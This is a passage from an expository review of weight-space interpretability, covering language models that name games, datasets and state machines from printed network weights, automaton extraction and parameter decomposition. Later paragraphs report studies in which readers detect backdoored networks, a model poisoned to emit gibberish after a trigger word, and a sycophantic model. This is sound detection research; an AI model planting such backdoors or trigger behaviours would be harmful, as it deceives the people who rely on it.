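$$m_c(r,s) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{32} w_{j,(c,r,s)}^2}\,,$$

and plots the results as a heatmap. In the agent channel, Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom and Pong's as a column. The Pac-Man heatmap shows the corridors of the maze. Goedecke expects that most people could name at least three of the four games from these pictures.

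The weights for a cell where a given kind of object never appears stay at their small initial values, as do the weights for blank pixels at the edge of an image. The heatmap is therefore close to a record of where each kind of object appeared during training. It can be read without any information about the remaining 7% of the parameters, which help turn the board into a move.

Astra had to find these patterns without running any code. In *What Did Astra See?*, Eam and Skye (2026) tested a related ability by giving Astra the pixel values of a playing card as one long list, without the picture's width or height. Astra's best guess, the jack of spades, was correct. It gave the same answer when they resized the card to an unusual width of 94 pixels. A model that can do this can plausibly also see a paddle or a maze in a list of weights.

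### What shuffling the weights rules out

The most thorough replication of the game experiment is *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, by Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute in London. They asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 about each of the four game networks three times, and each model named the game correctly in all 12 answers. On the three shapes, Astra was right in all nine answers and Opus 5.5 in eight of nine.

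Goworek and colleagues then shuffled the weights within each matrix, and both models' performance fell to chance. A model that relied only on layer-wise statistics would have given the same answers as before. The rest of the prompt also stayed the same, so the models' earlier success can't have come from its wording alone.

Other language models did worse on this control. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right game or shape at nearly the same rate with the real weights (11 of 28 cases) as with shuffled ones (4 of 14). For the shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%.

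*Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) showed that a model small enough for a laptop could name Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout from network weights. When Goworek and colleagues ran the same model 33 times per game, it gave 50 correct answers out of 132, compared with 17 out of 116 for shuffled weights. The model does get some information from the weights, but much less reliably than Willison's three successes suggest.

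Shuffling destroys both the heatmap and the network's ability to play, so it can't show which one a reader depends on. Shuffling only the later layers would leave the heatmap intact but stop the network from playing properly. If a reader still named the game, it could not have done so by working out how the network chooses its moves.

### Three new games

Goworek and colleagues approached the same problem by training networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. They kept the same board, channels and training method, and asked Astra about each network three times.

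In Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine fixed holes, and the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time. But it said the player collects moles by stepping on them, and it interpreted the hitting action as one the player avoids. An earlier network, trained for a hundredth as long, used only six of the holes. Astra found exactly those six and called the game a treasure hunt.

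In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship on the bottom row and dodges its shots. Astra answered "Frogger" all three times, although its descriptions of the layout were almost exact. It also worked out that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing (the asteroid can't rise). It never mentioned that the spaceship fires the shots.

The third game is a shooter whose player stays on the middle row and fires with "up" and "down". In one of three answers, Astra reasoned that if the player never leaves its row but "up" and "down" have strong, specialised weights, these actions must do something other than move the player. It concluded with 64% confidence that they fire at targets above and below. The other two answers described the targets as things to catch.

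Some of these details may be missing from the weights themselves. A network that dodges shots must represent where they are, but not who fired them. In Whac-A-Mole, however, a network that plays well must choose "do nothing" to hit a mole once the player reaches it, so that rule is part of the function the network computes. Astra missed the rule, although it read the layout correctly.

### Networks whose inputs form no picture

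Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested Opus 5.5 on networks that play Atari games. Their inputs are the 128 bytes of the console's memory, in an order unrelated to positions on the screen, so there is no board to reconstruct. Every network has the same inputs and the same 18 possible actions. Kundu wrote the grading rules before the first trial and included untrained networks, which Opus correctly called untrained.

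Opus named the game in 14 of 20 attempts. It was right about Pong and Freeway every time and about Breakout four times out of five, but never about Ms. Pac-Man. For Pong and Breakout, it found the bytes with the largest weights and recalled from published lists what those bytes store. It also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but recalled no list that matched them. For Freeway, the output layer strongly favored every action that moves up.

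Kundu's next experiment shows that a network's shape can strongly influence Opus's answer. The networks solve four standard control problems, such as balancing a pole, and Kundu padded them with unused inputs and outputs so that all four had the same shape. The first shape, with eight inputs and four outputs, matched the lunar-landing problem, and Opus gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts. The second shape matched a different public benchmark, and Opus named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. Opus was right in the seven answers that mentioned padding or unused inputs and wrong in the other 21. In one of the correct answers, it identified the unused inputs by noticing that training had not changed their weights.

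In the language experiment, Opus could analyse the weights with Python. All 15 of its answers included the measured copying head, which it found by multiplying the matrices that determine which positions a head attends to and what it copies. Finding such a head requires combining weights from different layers, so this is information about how the network works. But Opus named English as the training language all 15 times, although only a third of the attempts concerned the English network. It estimated that the network trained on Python distinguishes 75 to 100 characters, far more than the other two, but did not conclude that the training text was code.

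Astra had named all three languages correctly in the original experiment. The two studies used different language models and different networks, so it is unclear which difference explains the gap.

### Image classifiers and familiar datasets

Ahmed's audit tested how much Opus 5.5 depends on prior knowledge of a dataset. Ahmed trained convolutional networks of about 125,000 parameters on five image datasets and gave Opus the printed weights, without tools or the names of the dataset and its classes.

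One of the five is CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small colour photographs with four classes of vehicle and six of animal. Opus named it with 90% confidence for one network and 92% for another, and the pattern it cited as evidence is present in the weights. The output-layer weights from several hidden neurons have one sign for outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, which are the vehicles in the dataset's standard order, and the opposite sign for the other six.

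Ahmed then reordered the outputs so that the vehicles became numbers 2, 4, 5 and 7. This changes only the link between a number and its usual name, so anyone who knows the new numbering can use the network as before. A separate control shuffled the weights within each array.

| Network | Accuracy | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 90% |
| Outputs reordered | 82.4% | CIFAR-10 | 72% |
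| Weights shuffled | 7.8% | CIFAR-10 | 45% |

With the reordered network, Opus found the group of four outputs in its new position, which it could only have done by reading the weights. But it still named the classes as if they were in the standard order. It labeled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse, and all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong. A reader that had traced visual features through the network to the outputs would not have needed the standard order.

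Opus needed little evidence to suggest CIFAR-10, as the result for the shuffled network shows. Images of 32 by 32 pixels and ten outputs are enough to suggest it, and Opus gave the same answer for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food.

Some of its deductions about training were much better. The prompt described every network's input as a colour image, but for two networks trained on Japanese characters, Opus worked out that the three colour channels were identical. Each first-layer filter has 27 inputs, and the software draws its initial weights between $-1/\sqrt{27}$ and $1/\sqrt{27}$. As with the grey datasets of Eilertsen and colleagues, training on identical channels doesn't change the differences between corresponding weights, so these can never exceed

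$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{27}} \approx 0.385.$$

The largest differences were 0.367 and 0.345. This evidence isn't conclusive, because two lightly trained networks for colour photographs of food also stayed below the limit. Opus then named the dataset as MNIST, which is more famous.

Opus made its most striking mistake on a network that classifies satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. It said with 70% confidence that the images were photographs of animals, and it got none of the six classes right. It had found a feature for dark green that favours output 4, which stands for trees, but it labelled that output "frog".

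Ahmed ran most configurations only once, on networks from a single random seed, and tested only one language model. The prompt in the reordering test also invited Opus to name a well-known dataset. Opus had no calculator, and Ahmed never asked it to compute a network's output for a given image. The evidence that it skipped most of the middle layers is mainly its own descriptions of what it did. The experiment shows that Opus can name a familiar dataset and still describe the function incorrectly, but not what it could do with code.

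### Recovering a complete state machine

In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, Crayton (2026) asked for an exact description of the function instead of a name. The networks play a repeated game in which each side chooses between two actions, such as cooperating and defecting. They are simple recurrent networks with 32 hidden relu neurons and 1,218 weights. In each round they receive the opponent's previous action, and the hidden state holds everything else they remember.

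A single neuron is enough to show what a reader has to work out. Let

$$h_t = \mathrm{relu}(w\,h_{t-1} + x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the opponent has just defected and 0 otherwise, and suppose the network defects whenever $h_t$ is above 0.3. After a single defection, $h$ takes the values $1, w, w^2, \dots$ With $w = 0$, the network retaliates once. With $w = 0.5$, it retaliates for two rounds, because 1 and 0.5 are above the threshold and 0.25 is not. With $w = 1$, it never forgives. To distinguish these strategies, one has to combine a recurrent weight with the output threshold and follow the result over several rounds.

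Crayton gave the weights to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a midsize open model, which had to work without tools. The model had to return the state machine that the network implements, meaning a list of states with an action for each and rules for moving between them. A reply counted as correct if its state machine matched the network's actions after every sequence of up to ten opponent moves. Of the model's 66 replies, 62 were correct.

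Most of these networks came from a program that translates a state machine directly into weights. Crayton disguised some of them by renumbering and rescaling the hidden neurons and adding spare ones, none of which changes the function they compute. A third group was trained by gradient descent.

| Origin of the network | All machines | Six machines found in every group |
|---|---|---|
| Translated directly | 22 of 24 | 16 of 18 |
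| Translated and disguised | 22 of 24 | 18 of 18 |
| Trained | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The trained networks were no harder to read, though this group doesn't include the two largest machines, which training failed to reproduce exactly. Summary statistics can't explain the successes. Crayton found that 22 summary statistics could be used to determine the number of states in the directly translated networks, but not to distinguish two well-known strategies with the same number of states.

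In a separate test on translated and disguised networks, the model listed the network's action after each of 15 short histories and got the whole list right in 34 of 36 replies. It was right in 10 of 12 replies about randomly generated machines, so familiarity with named strategies was not essential. It was much worse at finding faults. When shown a network with the wrong action in one state, it identified the first wrong round in only 5 of 18 replies, though that task also requires working out what the best strategy would have done. All these results come from one language model, with three replies per network.

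Goworek and colleagues found an equally exact case in a larger network, which Astra had written to play Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Astra and Opus 5.5 each translated the network back into a Python program, using code to analyse the weights but not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both models also translated three networks written by other language models. Two of these play badly, and the translations reproduced their mistakes, which the models couldn't have done just by knowing how to play Breakout well.

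However, networks written by language models are unlike trained networks. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) studied such networks on unpublished games. When the language models could also choose the architecture, 93% of the parameters were exactly zero, and most of the others were small integers or powers of two. Lehmann describes these networks as programs in network form, so translating them back into code is much easier than reading a trained network.

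### Simulation in separate steps

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a three-billion-parameter language model specifically to read the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Each row of a weight matrix enters the language model as a vector in place of a word, so the model doesn't have to interpret printed digits. It has to predict the small transformer's output from the weights and an input. Kabra and colleagues used a different transformer at every training step, so memorising particular networks didn't help.

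The reader learned to multiply a matrix by a vector, but it couldn't carry out several operations in a row. Kabra and colleagues tested this on the feedforward part of the transformer, which computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = h + W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h),$$

where GELU is a smooth relative of relu. The reader's accuracy stopped rising at 45%. A classifier that ignores both matrices and uses only $h$ reaches 45.1%, so the reader had apparently learned to copy $h$ and disregard the weights.

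Kabra and colleagues then split the computation into five passes through the reader, one for each multiplication by a weight matrix. Ordinary code applies the nonlinear functions and feeds each result into the next pass. With this setup, the predictions were 99.0% accurate on unseen transformers. The reader extracts the necessary information from each matrix, but the code contains the order of the steps, so only the combined system simulates the function.

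A second experiment suggests that a reader can detect something unusual in a network without being able to simulate it. Kabra and colleagues trained readers to answer questions about harmless anomalies in weights, then tested them on networks with a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a particular trigger. A reader trained from scratch rated a randomly chosen network with a backdoor as more suspicious than a clean one 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a reader that had first learned to simulate networks. The questions are mostly about statistics of the weights, and knowing how to simulate a network is little help in answering them.

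### What makes a network easier to read

Following a network's computation by hand quickly becomes impractical as the network gets larger. One round of Crayton's game takes fewer than 1,200 multiplications, while one image in the standard version of Ahmed's classifiers takes about 2.9 million, because each filter slides over the whole picture. Opus could produce at most 128,000 tokens before its reply was cut off, so it had no realistic way to write out the computation for even one image. Its failure on the satellite network is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the weights.

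Zeros also make a network easier to read. A reader can ignore 96% of the weights in Astra's Breakout network and treat most of the remaining neurons as switches. Crayton's trained networks show that a network doesn't need this kind of design to be readable when it is small and its behaviour fits into a few states. No experiment has yet tested whether a language model can recover an equally simple rule from a trained network a hundred times larger.

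Labels on the inputs help in a different way, by showing what a large weight refers to. Presenting the board games' 500 inputs in random order without channel names would remove this help. The network would compute the same function of the renumbered inputs, but the heatmap would no longer form a picture. In Kundu's similar Atari experiment, Opus often replaced the missing labels with a remembered list.

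Familiar datasets affect Opus's answer more than its reading of the weights. With Ahmed's reordered network and Kundu's padded ones, Opus noticed real features of the weights and then matched them to a benchmark it knew. The effects of familiarity and network size are hard to separate in these experiments, because the networks for the unfamiliar image datasets were much larger than those for Crayton's unfamiliar state machines.

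Language models that read another language model's weights have so far found it easier to detect a change than to work out what it does. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra, which could read files but not run code, the printed weights of two models with 190 million parameters. They had trained one of the two to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Astra picked the altered model in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoned examples had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they came only at the end. Guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time.

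In the ten successful runs, Astra's evidence was again in the input layer. Training had changed the vectors of certain rare tokens in one model and left them at their initial values in the other. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. Astra did not find the real trigger in any run.

Kundu got a better result on sycophancy, where Opus picked the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all six attempts. Opus had code, the vocabulary and the matrix that links the model's internal vectors to words, and it knew which behaviour to look for. It could therefore calculate which attention heads copy answer labels such as "A" or "B" into the output, and choose the model whose heads did this more strongly.

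## What a correct answer shows about understanding

The last step of the argument goes from success at task identification to "genuine understanding" of what a network computes. Take a recurrent network trained to continue strings of $n$ *a*'s followed by $n+1$ *b*'s, such as *abb* and *aabbb*. This language, $a^n b^{n+1}$, is a simpler relative of those in the 2024 zoo, with a single offset of 1. Someone who has the network's weights might be able to do any of four things:

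1. pick the network's task from a known list, for example by naming the offset as 1 out of six possible values;
2. predict the network's outputs on new inputs;
3. state the rule that the network follows;
4. explain how the network's parts carry out that rule.

The task-prediction experiment by Herrmann and colleagues tests only whether the label is right. A method could label the task correctly without correctly predicting the network's behavior, predict the behavior without identifying the rule behind it, or identify the rule without explaining the mechanism.

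### A correct label for a network that fails

An LSTM can solve this task by counting in one entry $s$ of its internal state. The start symbol sets $s$ to 1, every *a* adds 1 and every *b* subtracts 1. After $n$ *a*'s and $k$ *b*'s, $s = n + 1 - k$, so the network can predict the end of the string when $s$ falls below 0.5.

The count is exact only if the forget gate, which multiplies the old value of $s$ at each step, equals 1. A sigmoid approaches 1 without reaching it. If the gate has the value $f$ instead, the count leaks a little at every step. After $n$ *a*'s and $n$ *b*'s, when $s$ should be 1, it is

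$$s = f^{2n} - \frac{(1-f^n)^2}{1-f}.$$

With $f = 0.9999$, this gives 0.988 for $n = 10$, 0.513 for $n = 69$ and 0.499 for $n = 70$. The network is right about every string up to $n = 69$. At $n = 70$ it stops one *b* early, which would be correct for $a^n b^n$, but its task label is still an offset of 1.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) report a fault much like this one. They trained LSTMs with three hidden neurons on $a^n b^n$, using 3,360 combinations of settings, and selected the best network by its loss on strings with $n$ from 22 to 71. It was correct up to $n = 72$, but from $n = 73$ it accepted strings with one *b* too few, and the memory cell that seemed to do the counting had drifted slightly below zero by the end of the string. They also built an LSTM by hand that is correct for every $n$. Both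 networks had a training loss of 0.358 to three digits.

Further training may not close the gap. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) took networks that already solved their tasks perfectly and trained them further by gradient descent. With the standard penalties on large weights, or with no penalty, the networks drifted away from the perfect solution and did worse on test strings. A finite training sample contains some strings slightly too often by chance, and a network can lower its loss by matching those frequencies. But when a search algorithm changed only the weights of the $a^n b^n$ network, the test loss ended up just 0.1% to 0.2% above the optimum.

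Early failure can also be avoided. In *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and Schmidhuber (2002) used a different method of adjusting the weights. Their LSTMs learned $a^n b^n c^n$ from strings with $n$ up to 10, the same limit as in the 2024 zoo, and handled values of $n$ up to 1,000 and more. So two networks with the same label may fail at very different points, one at 70 and the other only beyond 1,000.

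An encoder can name a network's task even when the network can no longer perform it. For *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) trained 60,000 image classifiers, each to recognise one of 1,000 kinds of picture. An encoder that read their retrained layers named the right kind 71.3% of the time. Atkinson then renumbered the neurons in some layers without moving the connected weights to match, which should leave a network's behaviour close to random. The encoder's accuracy fell with each scrambled layer, but it was still far above chance with one layer scrambled. The fall in accuracy shows that the encoder used more than layer-wise statistics.

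### From predictions to a rule

Anyone with the weights can predict a network's outputs perfectly by running it, without learning what rule it follows. The emulators in the 2024 experiment don't provide a rule either, since they are also networks. Correct predictions on a finite set of strings also fit more than one rule. For example, the leaking counter and a perfect one give the same answers up to $n = 69$.

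Extracting an automaton is a stricter test than naming a task, because the result is an explicit rule. A deterministic finite automaton has a finite list of states, a table that gives the next state for each current state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the last symbol.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts automata with L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm. L\* uses two kinds of query, which check whether the network accepts a particular string and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the reply must include a string that it misclassifies.

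Suppose a network accepts strings of *a*'s of even, nonzero length. L\* first queries the empty string and *a*. The network rejects both, so L\* builds a one-state automaton that rejects everything. L\* then receives the counterexample *aa*. Adding an *a* to the empty string gives a rejected string, but adding one to *a* gives an accepted string, so these two strings must lead to different states. The string *aa* needs a third state because the network accepts it. The string *aaa* can share a state with *a*, so three states give the complete rule.

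The difficult part is checking a proposed automaton, because nobody can compare it with the network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues instead divide the network's hidden states into groups, starting with one group that contains them all, and treat the groups as the states of a second automaton. When the two automata classify a string differently, running the network shows which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping is too coarse, and the algorithm splits a group. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but the two automata can match each other and still differ from the network.

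The method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds for each of seven networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages. It also recovered the exact training language for 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. An encoder needs far more preparation, even for an easier question. Atkinson's encoder needed more than 100,000 training networks to become good at telling networks that accept only an even number of *a*'s from networks that accept any number. If both kinds of network have learned their language perfectly, running them on the single string *a* is enough to tell them apart.

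#### When the extracted rule is not the intended one

Extraction also revealed networks that had learned the wrong rule. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the extraction algorithm found that the network also accepted *25.net*, which has no @ sign. The automaton it proposed grew to 134 states before time ran out, but still did little better than chance on the training strings. "Recognises email addresses" would have been a correct task label for this network, and its test accuracy gave no sign of the error.

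The size of the extracted automaton can indicate how well a network learned. In an extended version of the paper, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2022) extracted automata from LSTMs trained on random languages that need ten states. The automata from larger LSTMs that had learned their languages perfectly had exactly ten states. Those from smaller LSTMs with an average accuracy of 91% had 68 states on average and matched the networks on only about 90% of strings.

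The method has a more basic limit for the running example, because no finite automaton accepts exactly $a^n b^{n+1}$. After reading the *a*'s, it would need a different state for every possible $n$. An automaton for $n$ from 1 to $N$ needs $2N + 3$ states, which is 23 for the strings up to $n = 10$. Someone looking at those 23 states can see the pattern and guess that it continues, but the automaton doesn't contain the general rule. An automaton that covers strings up to $n = 70$, where the leaking counter first fails, needs 143 states.

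Weiss and colleagues ran into this problem with balanced parentheses, which also require counting. They extracted a series of automata from one network, each correct to one more level of nesting than the last, and reached eight levels in 400 seconds. Near the end, the algorithm found an unbalanced string that the network accepts.

### The same function by two algorithms

Even a rule that holds for every string doesn't show how the network applies it. A recurrent network could recognise $a^n b^{n+1}$ by counting or by scaling. With scaling, it starts with the value 1, halves it for every *a*, doubles it for every *b*, and ends the string when the value reaches 2. The table shows both methods applied to *aabbb*.

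| Symbol read | start | *a* | *a* | *b* | *b* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (end at 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scaling (end at 2) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |

With exact arithmetic, the two methods agree for every $n$. Training has produced solutions that resemble each of them. The trained LSTM of Lan and colleagues had a cell that counted up and down, if imperfectly. The simple recurrent network that Wiles and Elman (1995) studied in *Learning to count without a counter* was closer to scaling. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997) report that the network's state contracts during the first half of the string, expands at a matching rate during the second, and also oscillates around fixed points. In networks trained on related prediction tasks, Bodén and Blair (2003) found two main types of solution, damped oscillation and spiralling around fixed points.

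Weiss and colleagues' method would extract the same automata from an ideal counting network and an ideal scaling network, because L\* builds the smallest automaton consistent with the network's answers. A functionalist encoder also can't distinguish them if their outputs agree on every probe. But its probes needn't be valid symbols, and two networks that agree on all strings may produce different outputs for an input halfway between *a* and *b*.

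#### Clocks and pizzas

The best-known example of one task with two algorithms comes from modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks place each number on a circle, with number $a$ at the angle $wa$. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the scores for a possible answer $c$ are

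$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying the inputs. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which puts the result inside the circle, and works out which slice it lies in. Both give the highest score to the correct sum. But Pizza's scores are very small when $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their average lies close to the centre. Networks compensate by combining several circles on which the numbers have different spacings.

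Zhong and colleagues found that when they kept only one circle in a network without adjustable attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. An encoder that records the scores can therefore distinguish a perfect Clock from a perfect Pizza, but one that records only the chosen answer can't.

What a correct answer shows also depends on what counts as a different algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out one abstract procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that, in the original account of Pizza, Zhong and colleagues confirmed what the feedforward layer computes by trying every input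 but did not explain how the layer computes it.

### Is it a defect to miss the algorithm?

Mathematicians usually define a function as a set of input-output pairs. By that definition, the ideal counting and scaling networks compute the same function on strings, and an encoder that represents them identically has made no mistake. If a function is instead a procedure, the networks compute different functions and the encoder has missed the difference. The claim that identifying a network's task requires understanding its "function" is much easier to defend in the first sense, since the encoders that did best at it had access only to inputs and outputs. But Herrmann and colleagues say a zoo needs networks that differ "algorithmically", which is closer to the second sense.

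In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated these questions by distinguishing three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. In the running example, the computation is continuing a string so that it has one more *b* than *a*'s. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps, such as counting or scaling. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. Their nearest equivalent in a neural network is the particular neurons and weights. Renumbering the neurons changes only the implementation, while replacing counting with scaling also changes the algorithm.

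One can reasonably hold that behaviour is all there is to capture. If two networks give the same output for every input, a user can replace either with the other and notice no difference, except perhaps in speed. Agreement between outputs is also a clear criterion, whereas descriptions of mechanism have no obvious stopping point, as the successive accounts of how networks do modular addition show.

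Those who want to know the mechanism can reply that nobody observes a network's complete behaviour. The two methods for $a^n b^{n+1}$ agree for every $n$ only in exact arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, halving 1 a total of 150 times gives zero, and doubling zero still gives zero. The scaling network would then predict more *b*'s forever, while the counter stays exact into the millions. A test with strings up to $n = 100$ would reveal no difference, but someone who knew the algorithms could work out where each one fails. Atkinson similarly argues for reading weights because tests on chosen inputs can miss rare behaviour.

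This reply matters even to someone who cares only about behaviour. No finite test can establish what a network does on every possible string, but knowing the mechanism can supply the missing evidence. For a perfect counter, the equation $s = n + 1 - k$ proves the rule for all $n$. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave proofs of this kind for trained networks. They selected networks for a short description as well as a good fit to the data, and obtained ones small enough to prove correct on any input for languages such as $a^n b^n$ and $a^n b^n c^n$. However, they found these networks by evolutionary search, and ordinary training rarely produces networks this easy to understand.

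### Looking for the rule in the hidden states

An automaton that matches a network's answers may not reflect how the network computes them. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for a relationship between the network's internal states and the automaton's. They generated about 500 random languages, each with a known smallest automaton of up to 14 states, and trained a recurrent network on each. They ran each network and its automaton on the same strings, recording the network's hidden state and the automaton's current state. They then trained a classifier, called a decoder, to predict the automaton's state from the hidden state.

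The decoders were not very accurate, especially for larger automata, and nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Michalenko and colleagues then repeatedly merged the pair of automaton states whose merger most improved the decoder. After a few mergers, a linear decoder was highly accurate. The groups often made sense. For example, in a language of simple email addresses, the first two states to merge both read a run of letters, but at different places in the address.

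Merging states makes decoding easier for any network, since a decoder with only one state to choose from is always right. Michalenko and colleagues therefore compared their mergers with random ones, which improved accuracy less. They also checked that their mergers largely preserved the transitions between states. Still, a merged automaton generally accepts some strings that the original rejects. Any two states of the smallest automaton differ on some continuation, which one accepts and the other rejects. A network that really gave both the same hidden state would misjudge that continuation for one of them. So either these networks had learned their languages imperfectly, or their hidden states differed in a way that the decoders missed.

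A theorem that Mike Casey proved in 1996 supports this reading. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) summarises it as showing that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its hidden states to correspond to the language's automaton. A correct rule for such a network is therefore evidence about its mechanism, but it doesn't identify which neurons and weights produce the transitions. The theorem does not cover networks that learned the language only approximately.

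Recent work extends extraction. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* clusters hidden states and keeps the most common transition for each symbol to build automata that also produce output. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles very large or infinite alphabets, so inputs can be vectors of real numbers. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that track whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Its method starts with a separate state for every input sequence and merges two states when the network gives them the same hidden vector. When enough states merge, a finite automaton covers sequences of any length.

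### Recovering mechanisms from the weights

All these methods run the network. Recovering a rule from the weights alone has worked mainly for networks with an unusually clear structure. Atkinson cites Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an encoder to recover the programs behind transformers, but a compiler had generated the transformers' weights from those programs. The language model that recovered state machines from small recurrent networks also succeeded on trained networks, but only for machines with a few states.

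Researchers have begun to recover parts of the mechanism in larger trained networks, though not a complete rule. One approach, parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into pieces of the form $UV^\top$. Each piece responds to one direction $V$ in its input and writes along another direction $U$. Training favours decompositions that use as few pieces as possible on each input, and requires that removing any combination of the unused pieces leaves the output unchanged.

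Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts of a network's weight matrices that process chosen inputs and leave the rest of each matrix in one large remainder. They tested the method on a language model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, using two lines of Python code as the inputs. The model completes one line by abbreviating the library name numpy to "np" and the other by abbreviating pandas to "pd". The decomposition produced 248 pieces. Removing the pieces specific to one line erased that line's completion and left the model's predictions on other text almost unchanged.

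They then swapped the output directions of two pairs of pieces. The edited model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", again with little effect on other text. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a correct label, because it confirms a prediction about how changing particular weights would change the model's behaviour, and the decomposition had not been trained to make such swaps work. An encoder that only recognised a training footprint would not show which weights to swap.

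However, Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the exchange on only those two pairs, and they call short memorised phrases a relatively easy target. If a network has several mechanisms for the same behaviour, the decomposition may find one and leave the others in the remainder. The method also doesn't produce an explicit rule. In a smaller model, it isolated 1,638 pieces that together process CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. A researcher still has to work out what each piece does.
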